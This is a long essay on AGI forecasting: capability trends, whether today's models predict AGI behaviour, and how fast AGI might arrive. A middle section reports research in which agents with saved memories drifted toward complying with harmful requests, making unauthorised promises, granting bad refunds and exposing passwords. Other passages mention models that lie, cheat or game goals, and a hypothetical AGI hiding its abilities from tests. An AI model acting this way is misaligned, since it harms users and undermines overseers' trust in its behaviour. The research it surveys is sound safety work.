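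Forecasts then began to err on the low side again. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The working week reported for Astra, about 40 hours, is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess, but METR would have to measure the newest models to show which forecast was closer.

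Another forecast was years too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the time horizon of models that must answer at once, with no written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released that September, is 15 to 40 minutes.

### ARC Prize's expectation about efficiency

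Even the people who design a test can misjudge how machines will do on it. Before ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, it expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, because it thought even a system that could finish the games would have to explore a good deal more than a person. Within six months of the release, Astra was finishing nearly every level in fewer actions than the human baseline.

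ARC Prize still sees its expected pattern in systems that use brute force. The leading models, by contrast, make almost no progress until they figure out how a game works, and then they play about as efficiently as people do.

A related prediction has held up better. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the efficiency gap on the two earlier ARC tests would take "fundamental science and new ideas". They seem to have meant computing costs, and Astra's games still cost far more than ARC Prize paid its human players. ARC Prize also priced human play by the brain's energy use alone, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game.

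Some of the experts' methods were clearly poor, so these mistakes don't by themselves show that capabilities are unpredictable. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from a few programs, and survey answers that shift by 69 years depending on the wording can't reflect much calculation. Better methods have produced better forecasts. Scaling laws predict loss closely, and a forecast based on METR's faster trend in early 2025 would have come within a factor of two of Astra's time horizon.

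That last success is largely apparent in hindsight, though. In early 2025 the faster trend was based on six data points, Greenblatt also had sensible reasons to expect an even faster one, and nobody had a method for choosing between them. The specialists in the 2022 tournament knew the field as well as anyone and still gave what actually happened a one-in-four chance.

ARC Prize's scoring formula penalises extra actions so heavily that the March scores did not distinguish a model close to solving the games from one that did not understand them. Reporting how many levels each model finished and how many actions it took would have given forecasters more to extrapolate from. But if understanding a game is close to all-or-nothing, those figures might also have shown little progress until a model understood the games.

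## Do present systems show what a self-learning AGI will be able to do?

METR's chart and Epoch's index measure systems that already exist. Anyone who uses them to predict what an AGI will be able to do has to assume that the AGI will resemble those systems in the ways that matter. Some writers deny this, and their argument has two premises:

1. AGI will learn in a different way from today's systems.
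2. A system's abilities and weaknesses come from the way it learns.

If both premises are true, the successes and failures of today's systems are not evidence of how an AGI will perform. For example, there would be no reason to expect an AGI to be good at mathematics just because Astra scores highly in it, or to invent facts just because Astra does.

### Is AGI a different kind of program?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, defends the most extreme version of the first premise. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years. He had no doubt that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to simulate any physical object, including a brain. He thought the problem was that nobody knew what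 brains do that makes people so different from everything else.

Deutsch's own answer comes from Popper, who held that people create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch argued that a program with this ability would be "qualitatively different" from every other program. He thought that expecting a machine to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. That criticism would apply to Turing's child machine and to most of today's reinforcement learning.

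Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win too, but it could also decide halfway through to play for the most interesting position, invent a new game, or refuse to show that it can play at all. An AGI therefore has "no specifiable functionality", meaning no fixed test defines a successful output for a given input. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* lists the conclusion, "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", among the points of a talk by Deutsch.

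Deutsch adds, in a passage of the full 2012 essay reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks*, that programmers can't specify this ability the way they specify everything else a program does. This was a fair contrast with the software of 2012, but it fits language models badly. Nobody specified that GPT-3 should unscramble anagrams, or how Astra should play an unfamiliar game. Deutsch could correctly reply that engineers, not the model, chose the training objective, but a machine that can't choose its own goals might still have much the same abilities as one that can.

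Things that differ in kind can also have a lot in common. Deutsch himself points out that people can create explanations and apes can't, and that the information that makes this possible must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore thinks we might be one idea away from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. If he is right, an AGI might differ from today's programs roughly as people differ from apes. People and apes still share a great deal, and neuroscientists learned much of what they know about human vision by studying monkeys.

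Deutsch makes bold predictions about AGI, and he bases them on people rather than on software. He argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given equal speed and memory, because any universal computer can emulate any other. He also expects AGIs that grow up in an open society, with full rights, to be no more inclined to violence than people are.

### Learning from text and learning from scratch

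Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a more detailed version of the first premise in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects AGI to use the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain, an algorithm that nobody yet understands. He argues that language models get their abilities "almost entirely" from imitating human text, and that people don't learn this way.

A language model trained on text in which a certain word follows a certain context will then tend to produce that word in that context. A person who hears something baffling, by contrast, will usually reply "huh?" instead of repeating it. People also imitate selectively. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of skateboarding, which you are more likely to take up if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does.

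A brain-like AGI would start from scratch, like AlphaZero, and have to develop human-level understanding. Byrnes compares it to children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't start producing grammatical language on its own.

The human brain proves that there is another way to be generally intelligent, but engineers may still get an AGI out of language models before they discover it. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he writes that he "won't argue for" this belief in the essay and that he could be wrong. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. They may be mistaken, but Byrnes's first premise is still a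 forecast rather than an established fact.

Engineers might also combine the two ways of learning. An early version of the brain's algorithm could work poorly alone but well when attached to a language model, and a company that already owned such a model would have good reason to try this. The first AGI would then get some of its abilities from human text. Byrnes doubts that imitation would contribute much, because language models already imitate better than any new kind of system would.

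Byrnes uses present systems as evidence about AGI, but he thinks that most researchers are studying the wrong ones. He counts brain-like AGI as a kind of machine learning, and he expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero more than those of language models. MuZero is a DeepMind program from 2019 that learned chess, Go and video games without being told their rules. He also expects the return of an old failure in which a program achieves its goal literally but not as intended, as when one program paused a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose.

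### Frozen skills and fast learners

A third version of the argument concerns learning speed. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines general intelligence as, or at least as requiring, the ability to learn quickly from very little data. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. A professional player who had practised 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of continuous play. On these figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did.

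The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaStar because it counts all of the program's practice but none of what evolution built into the human player, which Chollet would count as priors. It also uses a system from 2019. On ARC-AGI-3, the newer system Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. A defender of the essay can fairly answer that Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played those games, but a model with that training can evidently learn some new things quickly.

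The essay makes a better point when it says that we expect a skill to extend to new situations. If someone can play StarCraft, we assume that they could cope with a strategy nobody had tried before. Some top players have guessed that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the 200 grandmasters in each region kept meeting it and learned its habits. AlphaStar did not learn theirs. If the players are right, its rating measured an ability that would have kept losing value, as a bookkeeping program does when it can't follow a change in the tax rules. An AGI would have to keep adapting, but agents that keep notes already differ from AlphaStar in this respect.

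### Do abilities come from the way a system learns?

Samuel's checkers program is good evidence for the second premise. The version that learned weights and the version that memorised positions were weak at different stages of the game, so each version's weaknesses depended on how it learned.

The way a program got its knowledge had less effect on how good it could eventually become. Deep Blue and AlphaZero got their chess knowledge in very different ways, but both became better than the best human players. Some limits don't depend on learning at all. For example, no system can recover a payment that left no trace. The second premise therefore seems stronger for a system's particular weaknesses than for the range of things it can do.

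Byrnes puts a number on it for language models. When a model produces something skilful, he writes, the explanation is 99% that a human would have produced it in similar circumstances, and 1% the training that comes after imitation. He supports this with invented figures for a model that has to produce a difficult proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
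| Imitation of text | 0.1% |
| Feedback from people or other models | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

Imitation raises the chance of a correct proof by a factor of 10⁴⁷, and the training after it raises the chance by a factor of 300. On these figures, imitation accounts for 47 of about 49.5 powers of ten, or 95% of the improvement, which is close to what Byrnes claims. But a mathematician using the model would get one correct proof in a thousand attempts after the imitation stage and nearly one in three at the end, so the last 5% turns a useless tool into a useful one. That 5% also comes from learning by trial and reward, which is how Byrnes expects an AGI to learn.

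Byrnes allows that his rule might stop holding if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning. In 2025 he described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for models that imitate, and said it was unclear how to make them much better beyond that point. The forum essay asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. Within a year, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whose solution was in no training text. Either imitation can take models further than both writers thought, or the strongest models now depend on it less. Either way, today's systems are closer to a machine that learns for itself than they seemed in 2025.

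In-context learning, such as Astra's on unfamiliar games, narrows the gap further. Byrnes would probably call this the wrong sort of learning, because the model can't keep building new understanding for years. The 2026 benchmarks give that point some support, since agents soon stopped improving.

### How far one finding should move you

Most people who disagree about this are not certain of either premise, so it helps to treat it as a matter of degree. Evidence should change your mind only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. If honest and dishonest bookkeepers are equally likely to wear brown shoes, seeing a bookkeeper in brown shoes should not change how much you trust the accounts.

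Let q be the probability that AGI will descend from today's methods. Take some property that an AGI might have, such as a tendency to hide its own mistakes, and suppose you start out thinking it as likely as not. Researchers then find this tendency in today's models. If AGI descends from those models, the finding is strong evidence, and suppose it raises your belief from 50% to 90%. (That would be right if the finding is nine times as likely when the AGI will have the property as when it won't.) If AGI comes from somewhere else, the finding is like the brown shoes, and your belief stays at 50%. Your overall belief is then

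0.9 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4 × q

The finding raises your estimate from 50% to 58% if q is 0.2, and to 82% if q is 0.8. Two people can therefore agree on every detail of the experiment and still draw very different conclusions about AGI, because they disagree about how likely it is to descend from present systems.

The calculation assumes that the finding leaves q unchanged. This is reasonable if the result was equally likely whether or not AGI will descend from today's methods. But a big success on a test of learning, for example, is more likely if today's methods are on the way to AGI. If a result is twice as likely in that case, someone who started with a q of 0.2 should raise it to one third, and their overall belief in the property would be 63% instead of 58%.

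It also assumes that nothing at all carries over to an AGI of different ancestry, and that is probably too strict. Such an AGI might still be a neural network, and might still learn from rewards that people chose badly. Suppose the finding raises belief on that branch slightly, to 60%:

| q | Overall belief if nothing carries over | Overall belief if a little carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 66% |
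| 0.5 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 84% |

The similarities between neural networks hardly matter to someone who is nearly sure that AGI will come from today's methods. To someone as sceptical of that as Byrnes, they matter about as much as the language models themselves.

### Reassurance and alarm

The same formula applies to reassuring findings. If a finding lowers belief in some danger from 50% to 10% on the assumption that AGI descends from today's methods, overall belief falls only to 42% when q is 0.2, but to 18% when q is 0.8. So a person who thinks AGI will be a different kind of machine has to discount both reassuring and alarming findings.

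Whether evidence from present agents is reassuring or worrying, the same question applies: would it hold for a self-learning AGI? People sometimes take comfort from the fact that present agents cling to wrong beliefs and forget what they learned, but dismiss reports that these agents cheat because "that's just language models". Byrnes wrote in 2025 that no AI was anywhere near able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He took this as a sign that AGI hadn't arrived, but not as reassurance about what AGI would be able to do.

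Discounting the evidence also returns your estimate to its starting point, which is 50% in this example. Someone who decides that misbehaviour in language models isn't evidence about AGI has one less reason for alarm, but no new reason to expect that an AGI will behave well.

Byrnes applies the argument mainly to good behaviour. He accepts that most language models seem nice and that this usually isn't a front. He attributes this to their training on internet text, where people who are nice rarely turn out to be plotting something. A learner that starts from scratch wouldn't inherit this niceness. Someone with no social instincts who watched a man queue and get an ice cream would learn that queuing is one way to get ice cream, but wouldn't come to feel that they ought to queue. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would see everything people do this way unless its makers found a way to build in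 something like our social instincts. That problem is unsolved, and he works on it.

Byrnes's alarm therefore has to rest on his theory and on older evidence from game-playing programs, not on the bad behaviour of language models, and low values of q don't weaken it. The theory's one prediction about present systems is that they should become less trustworthy as more of their ability comes from being rewarded for success. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than their predecessors. He acknowledges that buggy training environments that rewarded cheating could explain some of this, so the reports are only modest support.

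### Tests before release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it. The results remain useful only while the system in use is the one they tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing as developers retrain them, refresh their data and connect them to new tools.

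A self-learning machine would change without its developer's help. Byrnes points out that such an AI might fail to understand something when tested and work it out later. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds two ways a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe. A malicious user might feed it poisoned data, or the model might accidentally lose its safety training through catastrophic forgetting.

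A test before release examines the parameters θ together with the contents of the store s at that time. Even if θ is then frozen, s can still change, and several teams have measured what happens as it grows.

### Agents that changed as they learned

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a well-known set of software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it extracted from its own attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this practice, but only 54.4% afterwards, with the saved strategies in its input. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and it neither refused nor succeeded in the other 25% of cases after practice. The underlying model, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, did not change.

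One possible explanation is that the longer input distracted the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this. They let seven models do harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, with fixed parameters, and save what they learned. The agents then faced harmful requests, with up to three of their saved lessons in the input. All seven became more likely to comply, on every test. For five of the models, the team also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded in one of the web tests:

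| Model | No lessons | Saved lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the lessons caused the difference. This is also fairly good evidence that learning from notes is real learning, because a few harmless lessons changed how the agents behaved in situations unrelated to the lessons.

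Zhao and colleagues read through the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe and found that the lessons mostly described how to carry on with a task and rarely when to stop. In the simulated homes, improved ability also explained some of the apparent loss of caution. In 18% to 39% of the flipped cases there, depending on the model, the agent had mainly learned from the lessons to format its answers properly, so it now completed harmful chores that it had previously failed to carry out.

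Saving examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse more harmless requests. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its initial rate.

Problems can also arise in ordinary office work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose memory system had read two emails, one about a £15,000 severance payment and one about a £25,000 payment. The memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

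Such effects are hard to measure over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its violations increased over the months. But an agent with no memory showed the same pattern, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The team therefore saved copies of an agent's memory at intervals, tested each copy on the same 40 questions, and compared the answers with those of the same model without a memory. They used two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. Agents that searched widely across their whole past ended up with violations caused by memory on roughly 30% to 50% of the questions, while agents that mostly used recent messages stayed at about 10% to 20%. The team had picked questions that were likely to cause violations, so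 these rates indicate a direction but are a poor guide to how often violations would happen in a real office.

In another test, agents with access to a developer's computer became more likely to expose passwords as their memory filled with routine, unrelated work. Claude Opus 4.6 was affected least and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 most, which may mean that stronger models resist the effect better. None of these experiments includes a model from autumn 2026.

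The changes can be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and its behavior was steady until it collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. A few rounds before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds lead to high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the measurements are rough, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

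Updating the parameters doesn't avoid the problem. Shao and colleagues also studied models that set themselves coding exercises and trained on their own solutions, and these became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in agents that found that breaking their rules was rewarded. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning alone doesn't preserve good behaviour if the rewards are faulty.

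The argument about AGI's ancestry, if accepted, also applies to these experiments. They used language models, most of them with notes, and a machine that learned in another way might become more careful with experience, as many people do. The finding that the agents became less safe should therefore be weighted by q. The possibility of change doesn't depend on q, because any machine whose behaviour depends on what it has learned can behave differently after it learns more.

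### When to test again

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. Such an argument can stop holding when a system learns to do what it previously could not. The review recommends that every safety case name the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a new kind of use, and state the conditions under which the case no longer holds.

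Developers have mostly tied new tests to changes that they make themselves. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework aimed to retest a model whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents. Such rules work for a model that changes only when its developer changes it, but an agent that spent a year saving notes would use no additional training computation and would still have the same version number.

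*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that forbidding a system to learn after release is not a safe alternative, because the world changes around it and the system then either gets worse or needs people to step in, both of which carry risks. The paper adds that a system that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules without its makers training a replacement. These are fair objections to the idea that freezing a system makes it safe, but they don't make a system that keeps changing any easier to check.

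Firms already face this problem with people, and they audit accountants' work throughout their careers rather than relying on one early exam. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is what Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their saved copies, which a company could repeat every week on its own agents. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) suggests testing an agent's saved skills on later tasks as well as where they were first used. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office, but it also raised many false alarms.

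Repeated tests show only what a system does with what it has learned so far, and they depend on the system showing what it can do. As far as anyone can tell, today's agents mostly show this. An AGI of the kind Deutsch describes might choose not to. He also thinks testing a machine on its way to becoming an AGI could be counterproductive and even immoral, as he believes testing is in children's education.

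## Does present progress show when AGI will come, and how suddenly?

Even if AGI needs a new learning paradigm, that doesn't show when it will come. The paradigm could be forty years away, or it could already be in a paper that hardly anyone has read. People who expect AGI to come from a different kind of learning often conclude that it is a long way off, and they don't see the rise of language models as a sign of when it will arrive.

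### What 475 researchers were asked

The best-known evidence that today's methods won't be enough is a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey was part of a report that 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 others answered it, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

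The question behind this figure was about scaling, which means doing more of the same. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030, because they expect developers to add something new. The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of experts thought AGI was far away, though people often cite it that way. Developers have since added a good deal, including much more reinforcement learning and harnesses that keep notes, so the progress of 2026 doesn't show that the 76% were wrong.

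It is also unclear how many people the 76% is based on. In AAAI (2025), respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose the AGI questions, about 150 people answered them. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, so most had probably never seen an unreleased model.

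The panel's reasons are more useful than the number of members who were skeptical. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several abilities the panel found missing, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. Planning has improved a lot since then, but continual learning and structured memory are still gaps.

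### Less than one chance in a thousand

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 went much further. It put the chance of AGI within seven years, so by late 2032, below 0.1%. By AGI its author meant a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, and needs no more data than they need. Later results have overtaken some of the supporting claims, but not all of them:

| Claim in October 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
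|---|---|
| A model would fail at a video game it had never seen | Astra finished nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline |
| No language model had made a new scientific discovery | An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Performance on long tasks at a computer would not improve rapidly | METR's time horizon went from about two hours to about a working week |
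| Models need far more data than people do | Still true of training, much less true of learning a new game |
| Benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are at work | Still largely true, since none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee |

The essay also has an argument that doesn't depend on how good language models are. Its author accepts that someone will eventually find a better paradigm, but thinks it extremely unlikely that any paradigm could go from first idea to working AGI in seven years.

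A reader replied that in 2018 it would also have seemed extremely unlikely that an obscure method, described in one or two papers, would pass doctoral exams in every field and write proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad within seven years, yet it did. The author answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so their history contains no example of a paradigm going from obscurity to AGI in that time.

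The author is right about that, but the reader only had to show that seven years might be enough. One paradigm that got most of the way is weak evidence for odds of a thousand to one against the next one. The author also cited Deutsch's view, similar to Popper's, that predicting new science amounts to creating it. If that is true, nobody can say that a discovery almost certainly won't come by 2032.

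### How long does a paradigm last?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate how long AGI will take to arrive. He grants the sceptics' premise that language models will never be AGI, and asks how big a change AGI would need. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not language models. Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. So the change might be as big as the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, or of deep learning.

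Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a paradigm has lasted T years, the chance that a successor arrives within the next t years is

t ÷ (t + T)

The formula follows if we assume only that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. If the paradigm will last L years in total, the share of its life that has already passed, T ÷ L, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm ends within t years if L is less than T + t, which means the share already passed is more than T ÷ (T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T ÷ (T + t), or t ÷ (t + T).

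The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 it is nine years old, and the chance of a successor within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old and gives a 25% chance of a successor within a little over five years. He therefore argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs a revolution of that size should take seriously the possibility of one by the early 2030s. Many people who think language models can lead to AGI expect it at about the same time.

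The answer depends heavily on where the clock starts. Here is the same formula applied to four of the landmarks on Alexander's list:

| AGI needs a change as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason in writing (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
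| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Most of the disagreement about dates comes from unstated differences in which row people choose. Alexander makes a fair argument against the last row, that AGI will probably be a neural network because the human brain is one.

The assumption of a random moment is also open to doubt. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the formula gave an 89% chance (8 ÷ 9) that something would replace it by 2026, but nothing did. An outcome with an 11% probability doesn't refute the formula, but the formula overestimates how likely young paradigms are to be replaced soon.

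The wait is longer if such advances arrive at random at a steady rate. Alexander's list has three gaps between the first neural networks of the 1950s and the transformer, averaging roughly twenty years. At that rate, the chance of an advance within three years is 1 − e^(−3/20), or about 14%, instead of 25%. Alexander would reply that the next gap should be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. He treats Lindy's Law as an upper limit on the wait for the same reason.

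The formula also gives only the chance of another advance of a certain size, which might not be enough for AGI. The transformer was a huge advance, but if the sceptics are right, it wasn't enough. Someone who gives the next paradigm an even chance of leading to AGI would halve the 25% to about 12%. That figure doesn't allow for development time, and ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander expects the next delay to be shorter, because companies spent most of those five years building up computing power that they now have.

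These corrections matter, but they don't justify the forum essay's figure of 0.1%. Six of its seven years remain, and for T = 9 the formula gives a 40% chance of a successor in that time. For the overall chance to be 0.1%, the successor would need to have only a one in 400 chance of becoming an AGI by the deadline. Even at a steady rate of one advance every twenty years, the chance of a successor is 26%, and its chance of becoming an AGI in time would have to be about one in 260.

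Alexander ends with the bolder claim that the best way to forecast AGI is to extrapolate from language models, even if they never become AGI. He expects that when scaling stops working, companies will look for a new paradigm, try out the proposals they already have for a few months, and then continue at the old rate. But it is hard to see why the rate should stay the same. Byrnes points out that in OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, transformers and an older kind of network followed different curves as computing power grew. Progress under a new paradigm could be much faster or slower than under the old one.

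### When AI does some of the research

Language models can also affect when AGI arrives even if it does not descend from them. If they speed up AI research, they bring forward whatever that research will find.

In 2025 there was little sign of this. The forum essay cited an experiment by METR in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with an AI assistant. By November 2026, METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and AI accounts for some of that increase.

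If AI also doubled the speed of the search for a new paradigm, three calendar years would contain six years of research at the old pace, and Alexander's formula would give 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, instead of 25%. At 1.3 times the old speed, the low end of METR's range, it would give 30%.

The search for a new paradigm may not speed up as much as METR estimates for progress within the present one, where a researcher can make a change and see whether a score goes up or down. Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only as search engines and programming tools do, and never to become researchers themselves.

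We can test that expectation with an example from his own essay. To show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time however much people want it, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in November 2026, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. This is well beyond what a search engine does. A proof is easier to check than a new way of learning, which somebody has to train and test at some expense, so the success may carry over only in part. But we can no longer safely assume that people will have to find the next paradigm without much help from AI.

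### Thirty person-years

When AGI will arrive and how suddenly are separate questions. Someone could expect it to emerge over a single week in 2060, or to arrive in 2028 after gradual progress that began with GPT-3.

Byrnes expects AGI to arrive very suddenly. He guesses that once a new paradigm does anything impressive that looks like a step towards AGI, getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. He wouldn't rule out a single training run reaching both the first impressive result and superintelligence in the same week. He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that put the same gap at millions of person-years.

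A formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence helps to show where he differs from others who expect fast progress:

speed of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

Most of them expect the difficulty to be high and to keep rising, but think that AI systems doing AI research will supply effort that grows even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low, and that progress would be sudden even if no AI ever worked on improving AI.

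One reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He infers this from the human brain. The cortex is fairly uniform, and its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also has to describe the rest of the body. Yet the same brain, unmodified, invented farming, science and computers. He also expects a machine with that core to need very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card even for training, and to go from a newborn's ability to an adult's in a couple of weeks.

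His other main reason is that a paradigm that doesn't imitate people can't gain human abilities by copying them while it is still being developed. It would attract little attention until it did something that language models can't, and by then it would already have nearly everything it needed. The remaining work of making it faster and bigger and running more copies would be easier.

In his account, the ability to learn arrives suddenly, but the superintelligence wouldn't know everything at the start. If its training had never mentioned cryptocurrency, for example, it would have to spend a day reading about it.

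### Would weaker versions come first?

Some commenters on the essay doubted that anything would happen so fast, mainly because they expected people to build a bad version of the new paradigm before a good one. For example, a system might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain and still be useful for some jobs. One critic expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research.

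Another reader argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain must consist of many improvements that were each useful alone. This suggests engineers could also build it in useful steps, but they may not take those steps in the same order as evolution did. Another reply observed that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, whereas someone copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

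Byrnes accepts that the new paradigm will work badly before it works well. He thinks the early versions will do nothing that language models can't already do, so the world will get no practice from them. But if companies attached an early version to a language model, any improvement would show up as another rise in the existing trend. Byrnes thinks the language model's imitation would only get in the way.

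He also challenged anyone who expects gradual progress to name something that would let the new paradigm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. The critics named computing efficiency. They argued that the algorithm would need a long series of improvements to go from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient, and that until then progress would depend on how fast companies could add chips. The critic who made this argument at most length still expected the whole transition to take only six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

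The two sides differ enormously about how much computing power a mind needs. The forum essay mentions a common estimate for the human brain of about one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. That is thousands of times more than a gaming card can do, and only the largest supercomputers of 2025 could match it. If the estimate is right, few people could test a new paradigm at full size, and sudden progress in a small laboratory would be very unlikely. If Byrnes is right that a mind needs far less, tens of thousands of groups could run such a test.

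### Forty hours of Go

Both sides appeal to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started with random moves and played 4.9 million games over about three days of training. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

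One of the critics made a more precise claim, based on a graph in that paper, that the program's Elo rating rose from about 2,400 to about 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of the run. The first rating is roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, and the second is somewhat above that of the best. Silver and colleagues report that the program passed the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours, which fits the second figure. They rated that version at 3,739, but in a separate tournament with more thinking time per move, so the comparison is loose. Their text gives no rating for hour 15, so the first figure comes only from the graph.

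If the figures are roughly right, they support Byrnes's view. The program needed only 2.7 times as much training to get from the level of the thousandth-best player to beyond the best. This took 25 hours, and nobody did any research in that time. Progress did not stop at the human level, or even slow much there.

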